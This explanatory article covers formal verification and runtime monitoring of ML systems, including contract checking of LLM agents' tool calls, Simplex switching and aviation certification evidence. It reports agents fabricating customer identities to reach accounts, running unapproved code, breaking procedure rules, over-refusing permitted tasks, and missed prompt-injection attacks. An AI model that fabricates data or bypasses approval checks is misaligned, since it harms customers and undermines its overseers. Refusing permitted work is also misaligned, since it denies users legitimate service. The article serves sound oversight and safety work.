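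Miao and colleagues tested their method in simulated driving with different weather and roads. The original system violated a safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance. They trained a second neural network to produce the sets of possible states, and those sets were not guaranteed to contain the true state.

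### Limits on what an agent may do

A program can check each of an agent's tool calls without judging the reasoning behind it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, distinguish three levels of assurance, which for the refund agent would be:

- **Prompt-only:** the instructions tell the model not to issue unapproved refunds.
- **Code-checked:** a program verifies the approval and rejects the call if there is none.
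- **Capability-bound:** the agent has no refund tool, so it cannot issue a refund at all.

One study examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. In 82% of these places, the program ran checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met the whole contract the researchers expected. The coding agent CodeWhale, for example, checks the wrong thing. It tests whether a reply contains code in a certain format and, if so, runs the code without checking whether anyone approved it.

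The researchers used a language model to determine what each contract should contain. The model received a description of the call's purpose but not the code, and people reviewed its output. The 5.3% therefore depends partly on judgments about what was necessary. But some of the gaps had real consequences, since the researchers exploited 38 faults in running systems. Enforcing the expected condition in code stopped all 38 exploits.

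A contract can also limit the resources an agent uses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The contracts in the paper set budgets for time, money, tool calls and text processed, and end the task when the agent exceeds one. A shop that uses such limits should make sure that a refund and its entry in the accounts happen together, since the budget could run out between them.

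### The refund contract in ContrAgent

ContrAgent is a program that checks an agent's tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts in temporal logic. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, illustrate it with a contract that requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits a refund to $42. Its guarantee can be written as:

((¬refund) U approval) ∧ □(refund → amount ≤ 42)

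Suppose a staff member has approved a refund and the agent proposes to pay $50. ContrAgent adds the proposed call to the trace and updates the formula by progression. The approval condition is satisfied, but the amount is too high, and no later event can change that. The contract therefore fails before the payment tool runs. ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the trace and reports to the agent which contract the call would have broken. The agent can then propose a smaller refund or ask a person for help.

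The assumption in this example is "true", so the contract always applies and every failure is attributed to the agent. Xiao and colleagues also describe a version that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the data are invalid, the failure can be traced through the log to the service.

The formula has two problems that a shop would need to fix. Its first part requires an approval even in sessions without a refund, so it needs the same "or no refund ever happens" clause as the earlier refund rule. The limit also applies to each refund separately, so the agent could pay $42 and then another $8. The shop could allow only one refund per order or limit the total.

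### How well ContrAgent worked

The main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks from seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

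| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% is large partly because the agent in the first row never received the procedure. Compared with an agent that had the procedure in its instructions, ContrAgent improved safety by only 4 percentage points but success by 26. That agent often refused tasks the procedure permitted, especially when the procedure was long.

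ContrAgent added about 7% to the time a task took, which was about 2 seconds without any safeguard. Checking each call took only about a tenth of a millisecond, so most of the delay probably came from the agent's responses to blocked calls.

With a weaker model, ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, while the safety of the agent with written instructions fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, because blocking a wrong action does not ensure that the agent finds the right one. Even the stronger model sometimes stopped trying after a block. In healthcare, this lowered the success rate from 90% to 83%, although the agent had received an explanation and could have tried again.

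In another test, Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models and detected only about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute the misses to rules absent from the contracts, so the 98% may not hold for other tasks.

Two of the three authors, Yifeng Xiao and Johnna Liu, list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent's code came from that company's open-source runtime. They therefore have a commercial interest in the results. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

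#### Correct outcomes, broken procedures

Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to check recorded runs from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, against 37 rules from its written policies. τ²-bench itself scores only the final state of the database. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Area | Correct outcome | Correct and no rule broken | Same, ignoring one rule |
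|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25% | 0% | 19% |

The last column leaves out the rule that forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in almost every run with a correct outcome. Other violations matter more. In telecom, for example, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. A provider should report which rules an agent broke, because a single compliance percentage counts a formality the same as a skipped check.

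#### What a tool-call check cannot see

ContrAgent cannot judge what the agent tells the customer. If the agent wrongly promises a refund or gives dangerous medical advice without calling a tool, it breaks no contract on tool calls. In tests with AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. The rest led to calls with values that looked legitimate.

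The same limit applies to facts outside the trace. The 37 rules from τ²-bench do not include any that depend on information in the database. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report each call accurately, so the check would miss a second action that a tool performs without reporting it.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Where it suits | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|---|
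| Log the violation | Breaches that someone can still put right | A complete record and a person who reads it in time |
| Block the action and explain why | Actions that are safe to leave undone | A check before execution and a permitted way to continue |
| Escalate to a person | Decisions that need judgement | Someone with enough time, information and authority, and a safe way to wait |
| Substitute a safe action (shielding) | Systems that must keep acting | A correct model of which actions are safe in each state |
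| Switch to a simple controller (Simplex) | Vehicles and machines | A verified controller, reliable sensors and an early enough switch |

Blocking an action suits refunds because a delayed payment does little harm. Ignoring a steering command on a moving aircraft also affects where it goes, and may be the wrong choice. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool's result from the agent, but that doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

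After a block, the agent needs instructions on what to do next. ContrAgent might send a message instructing it to check the policy before trying again. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that puts a contract around every call to a language model and steers the model towards an acceptable answer when a condition fails. The model then satisfies the contract only with some probability, so the system needs another response if it does not.

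Escalation can fail when the reviewer has too many cases. If the contract sends 300 refunds a day to one clerk who works eight hours, the clerk has at most 96 seconds for each. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) warn in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that people tend to disregard monitors that raise too many alarms. While the clerk decides, the agent must be unable to issue the refund by another route.

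**Shielding** replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, so the system can continue. It requires a set of states with the same property as R in a perception contract: from every state in the set, at least one action leads to another state in the set. If the learned component proposes an action that would take the system out of the set, the shield substitutes one that keeps it inside. The set must exclude states that are safe now but make later harm unavoidable, such as a car that is still at a safe distance from a wall but moving too fast to stop.

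The substitute also has to be safe in context. In Gross's bridge-maintenance model, the substitute was to do nothing, which was always possible but could let a bridge deteriorate. A shield that changed a $50 refund to $42 would satisfy the refund contract, but the customer might be owed the full $50. An aircraft shield that relies on the same wrong position estimate as the controller may choose the wrong substitute.

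Simplex is a design with two controllers. The advanced one, which may contain a neural network, normally operates the system. If a decision module detects danger, it switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Engineers don't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe, but the switch must happen while the simpler one can still prevent an accident.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The decision module checks its position once a second, and the safe controller needs three seconds to stop the drift. The aircraft can move another 2 metres after reaching the switching point, so if the limit is 8 metres from the centre line, the switching point can be at most 6 metres from it. At a drift of 1 metre per second, the switching point can be at most 4 metres from the line. The module also needs a rule for switching back. If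 it returns control as soon as the aircraft is inside the switching point, the two controllers may alternate repeatedly.

Torfah and colleagues built a decision module for TaxiNet from 500 simulated runs. They argue that such a module should avoid unreliable data, which may include the camera images and the network's own output. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested relies on the network's internal values. The first version of Torfah's module used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the network's output.

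The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, at a place where long skid marks covered the centre line. The researchers added data about skid marks, and the new version switched to the safe controller after ten time steps on the marks. That controller steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended. The simulator supplied the location of the marks, whereas a real aircraft would need a map or another sensor. The safe controller was a stand-in that imitated a human pilot, so the experiment tested the switching but not a verified backup.

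For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a short program that revokes the agent's access to the order and queues the request for staff. The program cannot finish the conversation, but it has so few possible actions that engineers can check them all.

### What blocking costs in completed tasks

ContrAgent raised safety with almost no loss of success, which seems to contradict a finding in the review by Dantas and colleagues. They report a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. They attribute this to the agents finding other unsafe routes, but give the finding the lowest grade of certainty because it comes from a single study.

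*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In one version, the agent called tools directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and served as a verifier, checking proposed actions against the policy. A task counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule at any point.

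| Model and area | Completed without verifier | Of all tasks, completed safely | Completed with verifier | Of all tasks, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Almost no tasks were both safe and correct even without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures. The verifier changed the overall completion rate by less than 4 percentage points. Its clearest drawback was the extra computation. The agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, although part of the increase came from the added planning step.

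Most violations involved invented information. In one retail task, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Violations of this kind occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

The 94% figure comes from the same model and area, and it counts proposed actions rather than tasks. It probably leaves out most of the invented details. The verifier rejected only about 2,500 proposals in the entire study, and it would have had to reject several thousand to stop 94% of the invented details while still letting through at least one in most runs. Sah and colleagues conclude that a program, not a language model, should check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. ContrAgent's checks are programs of this kind, which probably explains part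 of the difference.

The agents also differed in ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted SOPBench tasks without any safeguard, while the small models completed at most 29% of the τ-bench tasks. The small models rarely recovered from a block. GLM-4-9B, for example, completed only about 6% of the retail tasks in which the verifier or the shop's software had rejected an action. A rule let an action through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs, too few to explain the results.

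The scores also measure different things. SOPBench measures success on permitted tasks and safety on forbidden ones, so ContrAgent's 90% and 98% do not show how many tasks were both correct and free of violations. Sah and colleagues required each run to be both. By a similar standard, Claude 3.7 scored 0% on τ²-bench, mainly because it broke the rule against writing text and calling a tool in the same turn.

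Kamath and colleagues' tests of Agent-C are a closer comparison because they also required completion and compliance in the same run. Enforcement roughly doubled the share of runs that met both requirements for the weakest model. Blocking can therefore increase the number of tasks completed compliantly if the check is reliable and the agent can find another way to do the task.

Before relying on enforcement, a provider should run the same tasks with and without it and count the runs that are both correct and compliant. If the count is low in both cases, the provider can check the logs to see whether the agent lacks a permitted way to complete the task. For instance, an agent that invents customer details may need a login page that supplies the real ones.

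## Combining the results into evidence for a regulator

An assessor deciding whether the taxiing aircraft or the refund agent may operate needs evidence for a claim about the whole system, but each technique supports only part of that claim.

| Technique | What it covers | Guarantee | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every run of a model | The property holds in every run, or with a calculated probability | The model represents the real system | The model leaves out something important, such as fog |
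| SMT solving | Every input in a stated range | A proof or a counterexample | The formula describes the network in use | The solver runs out of time, or nobody can describe the realistic inputs |
| Property-based testing | The generated inputs | Each failure is real, and passes limit the failure rate | The generator resembles real use | The generator rarely produces the faulty inputs |
| Runtime contracts | Each checked input and action | No action that breaks a checked condition goes through | Every action passes through the check | The harm involves no checked action, as when an agent makes a false promise |
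| Monitoring | One run, up to the present | No later event can reverse a reported violation | The facts in the trace are correct and complete | A label is wrong, or the warning comes too late |

### How one result feeds the next

Another technique can often check the assumption behind a result, or make use of the result itself.

A region of inputs that a solver has proved safe can be used as a check during operation. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) carried out the first step, proving regions safe, for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From about 2.7 million inputs with known advice, they grouped neighbouring inputs that had the same advice. They then used the solver Reluplex to try to prove that the network gives this advice everywhere in the region around each group. They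 succeeded for 125 regions. For another 52, they proved only that the network never gives one particular wrong answer.

One region contains every input within 0.28 of the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). The five numbers are scaled values for the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, and the distance between two inputs is the sum of the five differences. In this region the network always advises "clear of conflict". A short program can check during flight whether the proof applies:

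- The input (0.25, 0.31, 0.30, 0.33, 0.43) is 0.18 away, so the proof covers it.
- The input (0.40, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.45) is 0.33 away, so the proof does not cover it. Unless another region does, the system takes a fail-safe action.

The network's output for the second input may well be correct, but nobody has proved it. If each scaled value spans a range of 1, a region of this size covers at most 0.05% of the possible inputs, and 177 such regions would cover about 8%. A guard that accepted only inputs in these regions would therefore reject most possible inputs, although real encounters may be concentrated in a few regions.

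Engineers can turn a model's assumption into a monitor, such as the one TaxiNet would need to recognise fading light. For every result, they can list the assumptions behind it and how to detect when each one no longer holds. Where no direct check is possible, a substitute such as a detector for unfamiliar images gives a partial warning.

A solver may need hours to find a counterexample, but running the network on it takes almost no time, so developers can keep it as a permanent test for every later version. They also need to repeat the original analysis, since a repair may fix only that input. In Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, formal constraints guide the tests, and failed tests lead to corrections in the models and contracts.

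When the log shows a violation, engineers revisit the analysis. If a model checker proved that a property holds in every run, a single genuine violation shows that the model or the formula was wrong. Challenging a claim about probability takes more data. Suppose the evidence supports a claim that the aircraft hands control to the pilot on at most 1% of trips, but it does so on five of the first 100. If the true rate were 1%, five or more handovers would occur in only about one of every 290 such samples, so the engineers should doubt the figure. They can use the contracts to check whether the system was operating outside its assumptions. If it was not, either a component is faulty or the evidence about it is wrong.

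### Joining proofs and tests in one argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Civil aviation and defence already use assurance cases for certification, but combining a proof about one component with test results about another requires rules for calculating the combined result. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that applies such rules automatically.

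Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. They imagine a law that requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead in a certain percentage of cases, with a certain confidence. Each part of the car has an assume-guarantee contract, and ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a part keeps its contract:

- a formal proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verifies
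- simulated tests, which give a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds
- an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification

The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera that uses a neural network. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy. The system uses the median of the three readings, which always lies between any two of them. If the radar and the laser are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading is.

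The researchers could therefore prove that the distance is accurate whenever both sets of conditions hold, as they did in 35% of the simulated scenes. They spent all their testing time on the other 65%.

To combine two parts, ScenicProver assumes the worst case, in which they never fail at the same time. If one contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ and the other with at least p₂, both hold with a probability of at least:

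p₁ + p₂ − 1

The researchers assumed that the brakes perform as specified in at least 99% of cases, which lowers the final figure by one percentage point. The confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%.

A second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The table shows the proven minimum probability that each system meets its requirement, after eight hours of simulation.

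| System | Scenes that needed no simulation | Tests of the whole system | Proofs, assumptions and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the drone, the maximum failure probability fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. A drop of roughly this size is expected when about half the scenes need no simulation, because the same budget then covers about twice as many scenes.

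For the car, the combined method gave a stronger result after 15 minutes than tests of the whole system gave after eight hours. Skipping 35% of the scenes lets the same testing time cover only about 1.5 times as many scenes, so most of this gain probably comes from accepting the manufacturers' guarantees in place of test results. An assessor should therefore examine those guarantees first. If the radar fails in conditions that its guarantee covers, the 94.59% figure is no longer valid.

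Both examples are simplified, and the test results apply only to the simulated systems. The calculation assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. The car's result is far too weak for real traffic, since the car could still come too close in up to 5.41% of cases. ScenicProver prints the whole argument as a tree, from the final claim down to each proof, assumption and test, which an assessor can use to find the weakest piece of evidence.

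### Using the analysis to control the monitor

He and Schumann (2023), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, use results obtained before release to set the rules for switching between components during operation. Their system, studied at NASA, resembles TaxiNet and keeps unmanned aircraft on the runway's centre line. The work extends an architecture from *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022).

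The first part is SYSAI, a program that builds a statistical model of the conditions in which the aircraft performs well. Each simulated trip takes about three minutes, so only about 160 fit in eight hours. SYSAI therefore chooses the conditions for each new trip based on how much the result would improve the model.

He and Schumann applied this method to two networks, simulating a patch of dirt on the camera lens. The first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt.

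The second part is R2U2, a monitor that checks temporal-logic formulas during operation. If dirt appears in one of the critical places, the monitor switches from the first network to the second. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback component, as in the Simplex design. Another rule activates the second network only if all of these conditions hold:

- Centreline tracking is on.
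- The second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds.
- It is later than 11:00.
- The image has been too blurred for at least 10 seconds.

The time limits stop the system from switching back and forth, but they also delay the response. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres before the last condition can be met.

R2U2 can establish exactly whether these conditions hold. The claim that the second network is safe under those conditions is weaker because it comes from a statistical model of simulated trips. He and Schumann describe the monitor's result as "assured", but that word should apply only to the check of the conditions.

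They organised the work around guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2021. Its objectives cover the intended operation, the safety assessment, the data, the training process and the reduction of remaining risks. SYSAI's plots can reveal gaps in the evidence for these objectives. For example, a handmade training set contained only normal trips along the runway and none in which the aircraft enters halfway. The designers then have to decide whether to collect more data or accept the gap.

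### Checking the monitor itself

Safety arguments often treat the network as untrusted and rely on the monitor to catch its errors. This makes certification easier, because the monitor is conventional software that engineers can analyse with established methods. But a faulty monitor can miss a violation or crash, and the other evidence may not reveal the fault.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) distinguish validation from verification in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. Validation checks whether the monitor's rules express what the engineers intended, while verification checks whether the code that runs on the aircraft follows those rules. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, performs verification for monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses and that is unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot. A compiler translates each monitor into C, and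 CopilotVerifier proves that the translation is correct.

The proof method is called bisimulation. The paper illustrates it with a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures is below 18 °C. The Copilot version describes an endless sequence of temperatures. The C version stores only five numbers and replaces the oldest one at each step. To show that the two always behave alike, the tool proves two statements:

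1. At the start, the five stored numbers match the first five values in the Copilot version.
2. If the two versions match before a step and receive the same new temperature, they give the same commands and still match after the step.

Together these statements cover a run of any length. An SMT solver proves the second for every possible set of stored numbers and every input.

Testing CopilotVerifier exposed several bugs in the Copilot compiler, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, the sign function returned 1 for zero, although the language defines the result as 0. A monitor that used this function could have raised a false alarm or missed a violation. The Copilot developers have fixed these bugs.

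NASA's Langley Research Center used the tool for monitors on experimental drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying the monitors, the team combined the proof that the C code was correct with random tests for crashes and measurements of time and memory use. This evidence supported a decision about a research flight, which is less demanding than certifying a commercial aircraft.

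The proof relies on several other programs, including Clang, which translates the C code into machine instructions. CopilotVerifier examines Clang's unoptimised output, but the aircraft may run optimised code. For calculations with decimal numbers, the tool checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. It is sound but not complete, so it sometimes fails to verify a correct monitor. It also cannot show that the sensors supply correct data or that 18 °C was the right threshold.

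*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes a project that went further in verifying the part that chooses the response. An aircraft's neural network proposes a flight plan to avoid a collision, and a monitor evaluates it. Conventional software then selects a safe plan, if necessary from a backup planner. The researchers generated this software step by step from a formal specification and proved each step correct. They also used SMT solving to check the monitor's design.

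#### Proofs written by AI

Scott and colleagues needed just under a year to build CopilotVerifier, while earlier projects to verify whole compilers took teams several years. AI can now reduce the effort of writing individual proofs. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the Lean proofs for the braking car by hand. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which was about as complex, in a few minutes.

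As with proof certificates, the assessor does not have to trust the program that wrote the proof, because Lean checks every step. An AI tool could still correctly prove the wrong statement, but ScenicProver reduces this risk by generating the statements from the contracts. People then have to read only the contracts.

EASA (2026) takes a similar view of software tools in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should need an approval that matches the risk. An AI tool that writes proofs for Lean to check could therefore need no approval of its own, but a tool that only reports "no violations found" would need one if a safety-related activity relied on that report.

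### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining changes a network's parameters, so a proof about the old parameters does not apply to the new ones, even if the new network scores better on every test. Other changes also make evidence out of date.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains a network | Proofs about the network, error tables, test results, calibration runs | The formulas, proofs about the controller, the verified monitor |
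| A supplier updates the shop's language model | Tests of the agent, measurements of labelling accuracy | Checks on tool calls that work with any model |
| The system moves to a new airport or group of customers | Error tables, failure-rate limits, calibration runs | Proofs for stated ranges of inputs |
| Legislators amend the rule | The formula and every result about it | Results about other formulas, and logs that engineers can check against the new one |

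Analysing components separately limits how much work a developer has to repeat when one of them changes. If a developer retrains the camera network in the braking car, the proof for scenes with a wide vehicle and clear air still holds, because it depends only on the radar, the laser and the median. The developer has to repeat the tests for the other 65% of scenes. If the tests had covered only the car as a whole, all of them would be out of date.

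The results can be combined only if everyone knows which version of the system each result refers to. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating contracts as versioned documents that change with the model, its training data and the conditions of use. A provider could store an identifier of the exact network file with every proof and test report. The provider could then set the monitor to start only if the installed file has the same identifier.

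Newcomb and Ochoa describe another approach, which gathers evidence about a retrained network before it takes control of a vehicle. The vehicle receives new networks by radio and runs them alongside the active one as "shadow versions", while monitors check all of them against the same safety rules. If a shadow version proves safer or more robust, it replaces the active one.

Shadow operation provides evidence from real roads at little risk, but only the active network steers. If a shadow version would have turned slightly further left, the next camera image still shows the view from where the active network steered. The log therefore cannot show whether the shadow version's small errors would add up over several seconds. Testing this requires simulation or a supervised trial.

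### What assessors ask for

EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities lists questions the authorities may ask applicants. The table pairs some of these questions with evidence that the developers of a taxiing system like TaxiNet could offer.

| Question for the applicant | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| What are the limits of the intended operating conditions? | The assumptions in the contracts, with a monitor for each |
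| Does the validation cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions? | Separate results for bright and dark images, generated tests, stored counterexamples |
| How did the developers select and label the data? | Records of data collection, which no proof can replace |
| Is the model robust, and does it work on new data? | Proofs for ranges of inputs, error tables with confidence intervals |
| Is the role of the human operator realistic? | Trials of the handover to the pilot, training records |
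| How does the operator detect worse performance or changes in the data? | Monitors, alarm thresholds and reviews of the log |
| What can the authority inspect directly? | Formulas with their legal sources, proof certificates, version records |

EASA wants evidence to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also warns that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The questions do not prescribe a technique, so an applicant can answer some with a proof and others with tests.

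#### Rules in force and rules in preparation

As of December 2026, much of the material on machine learning in aviation consists of guidance or proposals. Aviation's general safety rules are binding, and EASA says the use of AI cannot lower safety expectations. The AI Act's postponed duties will affect aircraft mainly through future aviation rules.

EASA proposed such rules in November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements. The public could comment until March 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

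The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. An aircraft that taxis under a pilot's supervision could fall into this group, but one that taxis unsupervised would count as advanced automation. EASA covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning in draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on AI (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August.

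*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour. These methods could therefore help meet several important certification objectives in the 2024 edition of the Concept Paper. The report does not recommend a particular method or tool, so applicants still have to convince the authority that the one they choose is suitable.

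#### Technical standards

The main standard for conventional flight software is DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 gives guidance on formal methods. Scott and colleagues note that there are few examples of successful use in safety-critical practice. He and Schumann point out that DO-178C does not cover software based on machine learning. A developer can therefore use DO-333 more readily for a monitor or a controller than for the network it supervises.

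The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also published ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A draft of the next part covers statistical methods and refers to the 2023 standard for some of its requirements. An ISO/IEC draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems lists theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis among the possible methods.

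Compliance with these ISO/IEC documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, however, the authorities presume that its system meets the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. An international standard has this effect only after the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes a reference to it. Some harmonised standards were still unfinished in July 2026, so a provider that prepares evidence now should keep the raw results in case it has to present them in a different form later.

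### How much the published studies show

Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that apply formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical systems. Most concern controllers, reinforcement-learning policies and perception networks. Only one covers chatbots, and its monitor needs other software to convert the user's message into structured data first.

The networks in these studies are small or medium-sized. Many experiments use small benchmarks from a single field and include no validation under real conditions. Researchers often do not report how computing time grows with problem size, so a company cannot easily predict whether a method would work on its own network. Nearly all the studies apply formal methods only after training, and they rarely explain how to fit them into ordinary machine-learning software.

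The review excluded company reports and other work outside journals, conferences and workshops, so it may have left out real-world tests by manufacturers. Its search ended in June 2025, before most of the work on language-model agents appeared. It also left out studies that applied formal techniques but never used the terms "formal methods" or "formal verification".

More recent projects still leave a gap between simulation and real use. ScenicProver's results come from simulated cars and drones, and He and Schumann tested their switching system in a flight simulator. The NASA Langley monitors flew on real drones, but in the published work they watched for dangerous mode changes, which are much easier to specify than the correct output of a neural network that processes camera images.
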